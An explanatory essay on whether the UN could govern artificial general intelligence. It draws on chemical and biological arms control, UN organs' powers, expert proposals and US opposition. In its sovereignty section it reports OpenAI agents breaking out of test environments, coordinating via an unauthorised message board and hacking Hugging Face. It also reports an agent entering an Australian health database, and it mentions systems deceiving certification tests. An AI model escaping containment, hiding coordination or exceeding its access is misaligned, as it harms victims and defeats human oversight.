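# Can the United Nations govern artificial general intelligence? Lessons from chemical and biological arms control

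## What the question is, and what powers the United Nations has

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and governments disagree about whether anyone should set worldwide rules for it. The United Nations (UN), or a treaty body linked to it, is one candidate to set them. The usual precedents are two treaties that each ban a whole class of weapon: the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997. Some people want the UN to lead on AI in a similar way, others want no global authority, and others think a small number of states will have to agree first.

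According to ITU's biographical page *Irakli Beridze*, Beridze was a special projects officer at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that carries out the CWC. He now heads the AI centre at UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute. In October 2025 he discussed AGI with the podcast host Daniel Faggella in The Trajectory's *Can the UN Help with Global AGI Governance?* (2025). According to the episode's summary, which may not be in Beridze's own words, chemical weapons were narrow, outdated and in the end unwanted, whereas advanced AI is general-purpose, developing fast and wanted by everybody. In his view, these differences make AI both harder and more urgent to govern.

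The contrast between chemical weapons and AI combines several claims, and some could easily be true while others are false. Whether chemical weapons were "narrow" matters because a treaty has to define what it forbids. If states gave them up because they were outdated and unwanted, states may not give up something they still value. The speed of AI is a problem only if diplomacy is slower. Each claim needs testing against the history of the two treaties and against what states and companies are doing with AI. The contrast also leaves out whether an outsider could check that a state was complying with a treaty, which arms control specialists would ask early on.

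### What counts as AGI

There is no agreed legal definition of AGI. The definition above is based on what a system can do compared with people. The Millennium Project, a futures research group, gave a different kind of definition in its submission to the UN on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. That definition likens AGI to the human capacity for solving new problems, with humans setting the goals, and lists abilities such as searching the world for information, interviewing people by phone, and repeatedly rewriting its own code to become more intelligent.

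A system that beat most professionals at most desk work but never changed its own code would be AGI under the first definition and arguably not under the second. This would matter a great deal in a treaty, because a government could argue in good faith that its system fell outside the rules. The Millennium Project contrasts AGI with "narrow" AI, where each program has a single purpose, but one model can already draft a contract, debug software and explain a blood test, so that category fits current systems badly.

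The term "frontier AI" is easier to apply. It means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so regulators can identify them by comparing models, without having to define intelligence. The drawback is that a model that counts as frontier AI this year may not count next year, even though it will be just as dangerous.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, the Secretary-General's panel of outside experts, found in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that the bodies writing technical standards for AI share no common language, and that even everyday terms like "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" lack agreed definitions.

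### What "the United Nations" can mean

The UN is made up of bodies with different powers, though people often talk about it governing AI as if it were a single body. Beridze's own centre is part of the UN. UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes the centre's work as research and training for police, courts and prisons. The centre cannot oblige a state to do anything, while other parts of the UN can, to very different degrees.

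All 193 member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. Under the United Nations Charter, the founding treaty of 1945, the Assembly may discuss and make recommendations on nearly anything, including disarmament and the regulation of armaments. In 2024 it adopted two resolutions on AI, one on safe and trustworthy systems and one on capacity-building. These are recommendations, so a state that ignores them breaks no law. The Assembly's budget decisions, however, do bind its members. It approves the UN's budget and divides the cost among them, and a state that falls two full years behind on its dues can lose its vote. The Assembly could therefore require every member to help pay for a UN office on AI, though it could not make them follow the office's advice.

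Orders come from the Security Council, which has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103, their Charter obligations override those under any other treaty. A decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it. Most of what the Council adopts is not an order. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft Law* treats Council resolutions as binding only when they are adopted under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to the peace, though Article 25 does not contain this restriction.

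Under Chapter VII, the Council first determines that a threat to the peace exists. It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade or communications with a state. If it judges those inadequate, it may authorise military action.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* is the best example of the Council setting a rule for the whole world. The Council feared that terrorists might get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It affirmed that the spread of such weapons threatens international peace, which, as a briefing paper from the London policy institute Chatham House explains, allowed it to act under Chapter VII and set binding rules. The resolution bound states without ratification by their parliaments. It required every state to pass and enforce laws forbidding any "non-State actor" to make, acquire or use these weapons. States also had to control the related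 materials, police their borders and run export controls. The Council called on each state to submit a first report within six months.

On paper, the Council could probably do the same for AI. It would have to find that uncontrolled development of frontier AI threatens the peace, and it could then order every state to pass laws restraining developers on its territory. The Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

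The politics of Resolution 1540, however, make it a weaker precedent than it looks. The resolution dealt with terrorists and traffickers, whom all five permanent members had reason to fear, and it did not require any of the five to give up its own weapons. The Council also deliberately left the existing treaties, and the responsibilities of the OPCW and its nuclear counterpart, unchanged. The permanent members settled much among themselves beforehand. Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*, a disarmament group's account, describes an American draft circulating among the five for months before the ten elected members were brought in.

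A strict AI resolution would most affect the United States and China, where the leading developers are, and both have a veto. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on measures under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can block measures against itself. The Council could therefore impose AI rules on Brazil or Japan without their consent, but not on the United States or China.

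The Secretariat, meaning the Secretary-General and the UN's staff, has much less formal power. Under Article 99, the Secretary-General may bring to the Council any matter that he thinks may threaten peace, but the Council decides what to do about it. António Guterres spoke to the Council about AI in July 2023 (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023, *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*). The Secretariat's closest thing to power over states is its clerical role in registering treaties. UN members must register their treaties with it, and a state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before any UN organ. That duty would apply even to an AI treaty between just two members.

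Specialised agencies are separate organisations that states create by agreement and then link to the UN, so what an agency can require depends on what its members accepted when they founded it. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, produced a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. All its member states signed up to it, but it is not legally binding. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues note that it has been hailed as the first global effort to set norms for AI. The Charter also provides for the UN to start negotiations on new specialised agencies. This is one legal route to an international AI agency, but the states concerned would have to agree on its powers.

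The comparison with chemical weapons concerns an independent treaty body, the OPCW, which is not a UN organ. Its relationship agreement with the UN, signed in October 2000, recognises it as an "independent, autonomous international organization" (UN General Assembly, *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, 2001). The OPCW has its own members. A conference of all the states parties elects a 41-member Executive Council, and a Director-General runs the organisation day to day (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). The UN Secretary-General may attend the meetings but has no vote in them.

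The convention lets the OPCW impose heavy duties on states, including letting inspectors in, but only on states that have joined. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons, is likewise an independent body with its own statute and a link to the UN. A proposal for "an IAEA for AI" is therefore a proposal for a new treaty, which each state would be free to refuse, rather than for handing AI to the General Assembly or the Security Council.

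### Five jobs under one name

"Governance", like "the UN", is a loose term. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an article in a Yale journal, sensibly argues that leaders who call for a global AI agency should explain how they envision it, since existing international organisations differ so much in function and design. Governance covers at least five jobs, and a body can be good at one and very bad at another: scientific assessment, standards, the sharing of benefits, verification and enforcement.

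Scientific assessment requires the least from states. It involves reporting what AI can do, what the risks are and where experts disagree, so that governments can at least argue from the same facts. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence proposed an independent panel to do this, citing the UN's climate panel as a model. The panel would publish an annual report, with extra reports when new risks emerge. It would need no power to command anyone, but it would need information, and a few companies hold much of it because they know far more about their systems than outsiders do.

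Standards are shared definitions and methods of measurement, such as an agreed way to test whether a model would help someone build a weapon. By the Advisory Body's count, the main international standards organisations had 3 AI standards in 2018 and 117 by the middle of 2024. These standards are not consistent with one another, so the Advisory Body wanted an exchange that would keep a register of definitions and find the gaps. An organisation without legal powers can do this work, because a standard binds nobody until a government writes it into law or a customer insists on it.

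Sharing benefits means helping poorer countries to get and use the technology, and the limit here is mostly money. The Advisory Body proposed a global fund for AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) calls the idea compelling on paper but sees the UN's funding troubles as a major hurdle. Sharing benefits may also matter for the UN's stricter jobs. The OPCW's agreement with the UN covers the exchange of chemicals, equipment and know-how for peaceful purposes as well as the ban on weapons, which gives a state with no chemical arsenal some reason to be interested.

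*Should the UN govern global AI?*, from the Washington research institute Brookings, says the UN can convene more countries than the rich-country clubs can, and can widen access to AI. It argues that the UN should not displace other efforts, and that a single governing body should not be the goal in the foreseeable future.

Verification is a much bigger request. It means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping its obligations, which requires access to places, records or machines that the state would often prefer to keep private. The Advisory Body proposed much less. Under its proposed policy dialogue, states would share reports of serious AI incidents voluntarily. It raised the idea of an international AI agency only in some reflections near the end of its report, under a heading with a question mark.

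The divisions inside the UN system matter most in enforcement, the response to evidence of a breach. The OPCW can take limited action against a member. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* gives the example of Syria, which lost certain rights under the convention after using chemical weapons. The OPCW's members can also recommend collective measures to one another. To compel a state, however, they have to take the case to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

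## The case for leadership by the United Nations

People who want the UN to lead on AI know about the Security Council veto. They argue first that few of the people who would suffer if advanced AI went wrong have any say in how companies build it.

Some of the harm would cross borders. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, concentrates on two dangers. Terrorists or a hostile state could use AI as a weapon, for example to engineer a pathogen and start a pandemic, or developers could lose control of a system that pursues goals of its own. Even if a government regulated every developer in its own country, its citizens could still die because of a model trained abroad. Governments may therefore need to cooperate to protect their own people.

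Most countries have no laboratory that could build such a model, and until recently many had no part in the talks either. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of a UN news report. That is equal to more than half of the UN's membership.

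Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, gave a concrete example of this complaint at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown that November. She agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay for the damage if its AI agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to block the laboratory's models in an emergency. Barbados could pass a law demanding both, but the company, its staff and its computers would all be abroad.

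Leaving countries out also means missing some safety problems. Just before the summit, the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief that encourages countries to test AI systems in their own languages. Models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A developer in California may be slow to notice these problems if nobody there uses the model in creole.

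If safety rules slow developers down and raise their expenses, a country that stays outside the rules can attract them, much as a tax haven attracts companies. Other governments may then weaken their own rules to keep up. Guterres warned of "a race to the bottom on AI safety" in September 2026 (AsiaOne, *UN chief urges global AI co-operation*, 2026). Only an agreement that nearly every state joins could eliminate all such havens, which is why Cass-Beggs and colleagues want their rules to apply universally in the end, even if a small group adopts them first.

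The haven argument is weaker now than it may become. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, and few countries have them. Guterres said in Barbados that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lies with two countries and a limited number of companies. If the United States and China stayed outside a treaty, they would be the havens, even if every other country signed. Universal membership will matter more if training becomes cheap enough for many countries to host it, or if developers can easily move finished models abroad.

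Supporters of UN leadership value its legitimacy most. A rule is legitimate when the people it binds have good reason to accept that its makers had the right to make it, even if they dislike the rule. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out that a small number of people in a handful of companies are now making choices that could affect everyone, including whether to build systems that vastly surpass human abilities. Nobody elected them to make these choices. Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world, but he said in the same conversation that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are "not adequately equipped" for the shift of power from states to companies.

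Legitimacy is also useful in practice, because a government will find it easier to defend at home a rule it helped write than one written by rich countries alone. Poorer states that had no say in the rules might suspect that "safety" is an excuse to keep the best technology from them.

### The 2025 expert report on AGI

In May 2025, a panel of nine experts turned this argument into a plan for AGI. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents that does not speak for the UN, convened the panel. The panel's report does not bind member states.

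The panel's authority comes mainly from its members, who are listed in the Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, chaired the panel, and the other members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue. They warned that AGI could emerge within the decade and submitted the report to the President of the General Assembly.

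The report names six risks, which Glenn, in *Why AGI Should be the World’s Top Priority*, sets out at length:

- Humans might lose control of AGI and have no way to get it back.
- AGI could help states or terrorists build chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and large swarms of autonomous weapons could become a new kind of weapon of mass destruction.
- Attackers could use it against power grids, banks, hospitals and other critical systems.
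- A few countries or companies could gain economic and political dominance, with mass unemployment and possibly war as a result.
- AGI with goals at odds with human values could seek power and threaten human existence.
- Bad management could cost humanity the benefits, such as cures for diseases and an end to poverty.

The first risk, loss of control, is the strongest reason to act early. Governments usually regulate a technology after it has hurt people and correct the rules as they learn. They could not do that if the loss of control were permanent. Concentration of power is probably the risk the UN is best suited to address, because national regulators in the leading countries have reasons to prevent a terrorist attack with AI, but much less reason to stop their own country from becoming dominant.

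The panel asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI to consider four proposals. One was a global observatory that would follow research towards AGI and give member states early warning of dangers. It could draw on the UN's scientific panel, but that panel's experience so far is discouraging for anyone worried about AGI. Bengio, who co-chairs it, regretted that it had no working group on AGI, in comments that Glenn (2026) presented to the council that May in *Artificial General Intelligence*. Most members were more worried about present harms, inequality, human rights and the environment. Some members, including academics and people with links to industry, resisted discussing risks they considered hypothetical. Bengio expected the scientific panel to mention deception by AI systems but not the loss of control that might follow.

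This complicates the legitimacy argument. A body that represents the whole world will tend to reflect its priorities, and AGI is not high among them. Supporters can reply that the panel's members are entitled to put inequality first. But a state that wants the UN to lead because of the danger of AGI may find that a representative UN body prefers to work on other problems.

The second proposal was an international system of best practices and certification. Certifiers would check that an AGI system had been developed securely, stayed under control, did not deceive people and acted in line with human values. Security is the easiest to certify, since an inspector can look at how a company protects its model from theft. Honesty is much harder, because a deceptive system might behave well during the test. Glenn writes that leading developers have had no viable proposals for preventing the worst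 risks. If so, a certifier would not know what a safe system looks like either, and a premature certificate could do harm by reassuring people.

The panel also wanted a UN framework convention on AGI. This treaty would sort systems into levels of risk, with stricter duties at each higher level, and would set "red lines" that developers may not cross. The remaining proposal was to study whether a UN agency for AGI was feasible before creating one. Glenn gives a reason for caution about the usual model, the IAEA. "Uranium cannot re-write its own atomic code", he observes, so nuclear energy is much simpler to manage. Governments would also have to license AGI developers at home, and the UN would coordinate the national systems.

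Some critics say it is premature to propose new UN bodies before there is a clearer view of what the existing ones cannot do. Glenn calls this objection short-sighted because international agreements take years to design and carry out while the race to build AGI continues. Waiting for agreement about the gaps could mean that the rules come too late to matter. This is a good argument for starting to study and draft rules, which costs little and which governments can abandon, but it is a less convincing defence of certification, where starting before the science is ready has real drawbacks.

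Progress since then has been slow. Glenn wrote in *AGI Governance and the United Nations* that governments should get an international agency and national licensing under way within three years. In May 2026, a year after the report, the special session was still on his list of ideas for the council to discuss. The list also included a "Committee of the Willing" to carry out the feasibility study, and a draft treaty. Panel member José Villalobos was leading work on the treaty at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

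### How a framework convention works

A framework convention splits one hard negotiation into several. States first agree on a general treaty with shared aims, principles and a procedure for meeting again. They then negotiate protocols, which are separate treaties containing the specific duties. A state that has joined the convention can still refuse a protocol. Joining therefore commits a state to little, so many states join, and negotiators can leave the details until they know more.

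The CIGI proposal shows what this could look like for AI. The convention would have three aims: to share the benefits, to reduce the global risks, and to make legitimate decisions about the future of the technology. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest possible protocols on subjects that include access to AI, military uses and manipulation, but they would begin with one on public safety and security. It would treat AI systems differently according to their risk:

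| Level of risk | What the protocol could require |
|---|---|
| Low | No internationally coordinated regulation |
| Higher | Licences based on common safety standards |
| Very high | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
| Extreme | A ban until sufficient safety measures exist |

A council would make the political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, and an agency would set standards and monitor whether states followed them. There would also be the joint laboratory and a way to settle disputes. The third row of the table is the most demanding, because companies would have to hand over their most advanced work, which is probably also their most valuable, to a laboratory they did not control.

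The protocols on benefits are intended partly to promote fairness, but they could also help win support. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite figures showing that 37 percent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91 percent in Europe, so many Africans would gain little from AI without help. They mention a proposed "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would promise to donate all profits above some very high level, such as one percent of the world's economic output. They argue that companies should make such promises now, because it is easier to give away money that one does not yet have.

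Past framework conventions have had very different results. The climate convention of 1992 contained no binding emissions targets for particular countries. The Kyoto Protocol added them in 1997, but the United States, which had ratified the convention, never ratified the protocol. Glenn himself cites global warming as a danger that people have known about for decades without building a system that could reverse it. The ozone treaties went much better. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required no specific cuts in the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but the Montreal Protocol required them two years later and restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out.

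Like the ozone-depleting chemicals, AI has few major producers. But the chemical companies could develop substitutes and keep selling coolant. A company that gives up the most capable AI has nothing equally good to sell instead, which makes the climate precedent the more worrying of the two.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

National leaders have since endorsed a more cautious version of these ideas in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the Finnish president's office published on 21 September 2026. Its signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise. They also want UN member states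 to build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution".

That institution would set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which extra duties or limits apply. This careful wording does not require the institution to have its own inspectors or the power to tell states what to do. The demand for mandatory testing is also addressed to companies, although only governments can make testing mandatory.

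The original list has 22 signatories: leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The countries include Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. This is a rather narrow start for a cause that depends on representing the whole world. None of the permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia) signed. Eleven of the 20 countries are in Europe, even without counting Türkiye, and none is in Latin America or the Caribbean.

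The statement remained open to other leaders. At the Bridgetown summit two months later, Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Her description fits the Call, though it could refer to something else.

### A one-year deadline and no successor

At the same summit, on 23 November 2026, Guterres went further and called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted it developed within a year. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models and support for countries that need help to take part. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near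 misses, so that countries could learn from one another.

A "framework" here could be either a treaty or a voluntary text. A voluntary text seems possible within a year, but that would be very fast for a treaty with independent oversight, which the leading AI states would have to accept.

The next day he made the argument to the Security Council. He said that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, and that AI companies should face the same standard, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated to succeed him, had told the news agency AFP in September that the world should regulate AI like nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian report of the interview. She thought this would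 work only if the United States and China reached an agreement.

Nuclear energy and nuclear weapons offer very different models for governing AI. Rules for civilian nuclear energy mostly cover safety and inspection. The main treaty on nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, recognises five states as having them and forbids the other parties to acquire them. An AI treaty on that pattern might let the United States and China keep their most powerful systems while everyone else promised not to build any. It might reduce the danger, but it would be hard to reconcile with Mottley and others' complaint that they have no voice.

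Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will be responsible for his deadline. Even before he set it, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) had called the choice of successor critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*. The Security Council has to recommend a candidate, who needs nine votes and no veto, but as of 4 December ten straw polls had failed to produce one. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth with 11 votes in favour and four against, but that two of the four came from permanent members. Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA and probably knows more than most about inspections, had seven in favour and eight against.

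### What legitimacy can do

The legitimacy argument is a good one for involving the UN, especially in work that depends on wide participation, such as gathering evidence from many countries, sharing benefits and agreeing on common standards. A small group of rich states would do this work worse because it would not hear from the people most likely to notice what was missing.

Verification depends on access, and on methods that work once inspectors are inside. A vote by 190 states would not get inspectors into a data centre in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia. Supporters could fairly argue that legitimacy makes consent more likely, since China and the United States would each surely rather admit inspectors from an international body than from the other, but this only helps if both governments already want an agreement enough to accept outside inspectors. Legitimacy helps even less with enforcement,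 because the two states that matter most can veto action against themselves, and Washington has rejected global AI governance entirely.

As customers, states without laboratories have one kind of power that does not depend on the Security Council. Mottley wants the ability to switch a model off to be "a condition of the sale". In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, similarly argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to get access to markets. The Paris Call is a separate statement that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

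Barbados is too small to demand an independent evaluation of AI models on its own, because a company could simply stop selling there. If a hundred countries demanded the same evaluation, most companies would probably comply, whatever their own governments thought of the UN. The UN is a natural place for countries to agree on a shared requirement. Such a requirement would not cover models that a company uses only inside its own laboratory or that an army builds for itself, and those may be the most dangerous systems.

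## The case against a global authority for AI

People oppose a global AI authority for largely unrelated reasons, so answering one objection may not answer the others. The Trump administration objects to foreign control and to anything that might slow American companies. Ryan Nabil, a policy analyst in Washington, wants the UN to do more about AI, but through its existing agencies. Others worry about what a successful authority would do with the power to stop AI projects everywhere.

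### Sovereignty and the lead over China

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). According to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025), he said that a good future with AI depended on free citizens, prudent statesmen and "the independence and sovereignty of nations", and he had no faith in "bureaucratic management". He argued that broad over-regulation holds back innovation and encourages centralisation, which makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said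 obstruct progress.

Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi the following February (AFP, *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Trump made the case himself at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" and compared people who fear AI to people who warned about global warming (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). He refused to "stifle growth" in something he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He also said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026), and that the Department of Justice would keep watch on AI at home.

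The next day Kratsios was back at the Security Council, where several company chiefs had just asked for international safeguards. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". He was willing to talk, but warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

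Supporters of a global authority can reply that the United States has already accepted limits on its sovereignty in arms treaties. It ratified the CWC in 1997 and admits foreign inspectors under it. International lawyers generally see no contradiction here, because the power to make binding promises is part of being sovereign. The Permanent Court of International Justice took this view in 1923, in a case about Germany's refusal to let a ship through the Kiel Canal. The United States also kept some control over inspections. The American law that carries out the CWC lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although a refusal could put the country in breach of the treaty.

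Trump does not seem to object to every international check. *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that in September 2025, the day before Kratsios spoke, Trump promised an AI verification system to enforce the BWC and hoped the UN could help. It is hard to accept foreign scrutiny of American biology while holding that foreign scrutiny of American software inherently violates sovereignty, so I think the reply succeeds in principle.

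The precedent of the Chemical Weapons Convention does much less to answer the argument from competition. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical stockpile in 1985, twelve years before the country joined the convention, so the treaty mostly took away weapons that Washington no longer wanted. An AI treaty would restrict a technology that Washington badly wants. If it forbade everyone to train models above some level of ability, the United States would reach the limit first and have to wait while China caught up, losing its lead even if both countries complied. If China then cheated, the United States could end up behind.

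Whether the United States should give up its lead depends on how dangerous the race is. Doing so would be foolish if AI is about as risky as earlier industrial technology, but if there is a serious chance that developers lose control of their systems, being ahead may only mean losing control first. According to Roytburg, Trump has called the existential threat a "hoax" and said that the only safeguard AI needs is a "high IQ" president. Evidence from 2026 goes somewhat against this assertion. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Nobody lost control permanently, so the episode doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is, but it shows that containment can fail at a leading American company.

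The competitive argument therefore works well against a treaty that nobody can verify, because a leading country that complied would give up its lead to one that cheated. The argument holds against a treaty that inspectors could check only if the danger is also small.

A government that cares about its sovereignty might also reasonably want some international control over foreign AI companies. The Center on International Cooperation notes that on the day of the Council's meeting in September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia had not consented to this, and it has as little power over a company abroad as Barbados does.

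Washington is open to worldwide standards for AI, provided they are American. A July 2025 executive order on AI exports aims at global adoption of American technology, standards and "governance models", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Kratsios offered partners help in building "sovereign AI ecosystems" with American technology. This may be a good arrangement for a country with no laboratories of its own, but the country would still live under rules that foreigners wrote, with less say in them than it has at the UN.

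The American position could change with the government. The United States led the first of the General Assembly's two AI resolutions in 2024, and the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, noted the change of tone when Kratsios spoke a year later. Axios (2025) pointed out that if there is an AI disaster, the United States may be outside the agreements on how to deal with it. That would be bad for other countries too, because many of the leading AI companies are American.

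### A separate agency for each problem

In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil argues that AI causes problems too different for one agency to handle, an objection that would apply whoever was president. Autonomous weapons are an arms control problem, facial recognition is a human rights problem, and poor countries' lack of access to AI is a development problem. He wants expert working groups to identify where the UN has an advantage over other organisations, and existing agencies to act in those areas.

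Oversight of facial recognition, for example, could be divided between two UN bodies that already deal with the technology. Members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, write voluntary technical standards. The ITU could set out how to measure how often a camera system misidentifies people and whether it makes more mistakes with dark-skinned faces. The UN human rights office could say when the police may use such a system. In 2021 its head, Michelle Bachelet, called for a moratorium on using the technology in public places until governments could show that it met privacy standards and did not discriminate.

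Engineers and human rights lawyers answer different questions about AI. A surveillance camera that never made a mistake would pass any ITU test of accuracy and be ideal for tracking dissidents. If one agency handled both accuracy and human rights, governments that like the cameras could press it to consider only accuracy. A separate human rights office can keep objecting whatever the engineers decide. Neither body can force a government to take the cameras down, but a new agency might well lack that power too.

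If an army puts the same camera on an armed drone, the subject moves to a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Russia told the Security Council in September 2025 that military AI belonged in specialised forums like this one. It said Western states were over-represented on the Council and might impose rules that preserved their own technological lead. Russia may well believe this. But the experts' group works by consensus, so Russia can block any result, and a state that wants no rules has good reason to prefer a forum where it can do that.

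Nabil knows that narrow subjects can also be difficult. When UN members voted in 2023 on a first resolution about autonomous weapons, five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it and eight, including China and Israel, abstained, even though it was non-binding. Nabil's essay *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* counted arms control among the UN's strengths in the version he sent to the UN's technology envoy that September. In the later version, he replaced arms control with ethics and advised the UN to start with civilian uses and voluntary frameworks. He reasons that if states can't agree about autonomous weapons, they will find it even harder to agree about vaguer dangers.

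Nabil also thinks the comparison with nuclear energy is misleading. Reactors need rare materials and secret knowledge, and governments control both. AI depends more on data, algorithms and expertise, which are easier to get, and private companies do most of the work. This description fits AI in general better than it fits frontier AI, which needs huge data centres that an inspector could at least find. But it fits a finished model well once a company has published it for anyone to download.

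His proposal does not cover loss of control, which is a large gap. A general-purpose model still inside a laboratory is not a camera, a weapon or a development project. When the OpenAI agents carried out their attack in July, no UN agency was responsible for testing at an AI company. The ITU writes standards for communications equipment and networks. The human rights office could have commented on the victims' privacy. The UN's cybersecurity talks are mainly about what states do to one another, and no state had ordered this attack.

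Nabil sets long-term existential risk aside because experts disagree about it, and he concedes that new institutions may become necessary later. That reason has weakened since he wrote. The UN's scientific panel described the July breakout in a brief on misaligned agents, and the Security Council has now held a meeting on frontier AI safety that covered loss of control. Experts, including those on the panel, still disagree about the worst outcomes, but an organisation can investigate a breakout without resolving that disagreement.

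Critics of Nabil's argument are right that separate agencies would leave nobody responsible for loss of control, but this justifies less than supporters of a global authority might like. Nabil opposes a broad agency "without a specific mandate". A small body that dealt only with the control of frontier models, and left cameras, drones and development to others, would fill the gap and be consistent with most of his argument. It would have to work closely with the existing agencies, because the same model can be used in a hospital, a ministry and an army.

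### The danger of an authority that works

An AI authority would waste money if it were ineffective. It might be dangerous if it could stop AI projects everywhere, because it would have to know where all the large computers are, what they are doing and how to shut them down.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government might last for a very long time. Totalitarian regimes have ended because they lost wars or because their own leaders stopped believing in them. Other countries mattered in both cases, as enemies that could invade or as richer and freer places that showed what the regime had failed to provide. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours. Caplan therefore thought people should worry about this danger before proposing world government as a cure for other catastrophes.

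An AI agency without an army or the power to tax would be far from a world government. It could come closer if it controlled the technology itself, as it might through the joint laboratory that Cass-Beggs and colleagues want for very high-risk systems. If AGI is as useful as its developers expect, the laboratory's software could eventually outperform any government's scientists, strategists and hackers. Whoever directed the laboratory would be hard to resist, and by design nobody else would have a comparable system.

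Members could also use a less powerful authority for their own ends. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted by 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a report by the UN's own human rights office on abuses in Xinjiang, in western China. China's rules for chatbots require their output to uphold "core socialist values". If China and its supporters had enough votes in an AI authority, they could argue that a model that criticises the Communist Party was unsafe and should not get a certificate. Russia has raised the same concern about Western influence. Nabil's plan is also vulnerable. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including the surveillance firm Dahua, were shaping the ITU's standards for facial recognition.

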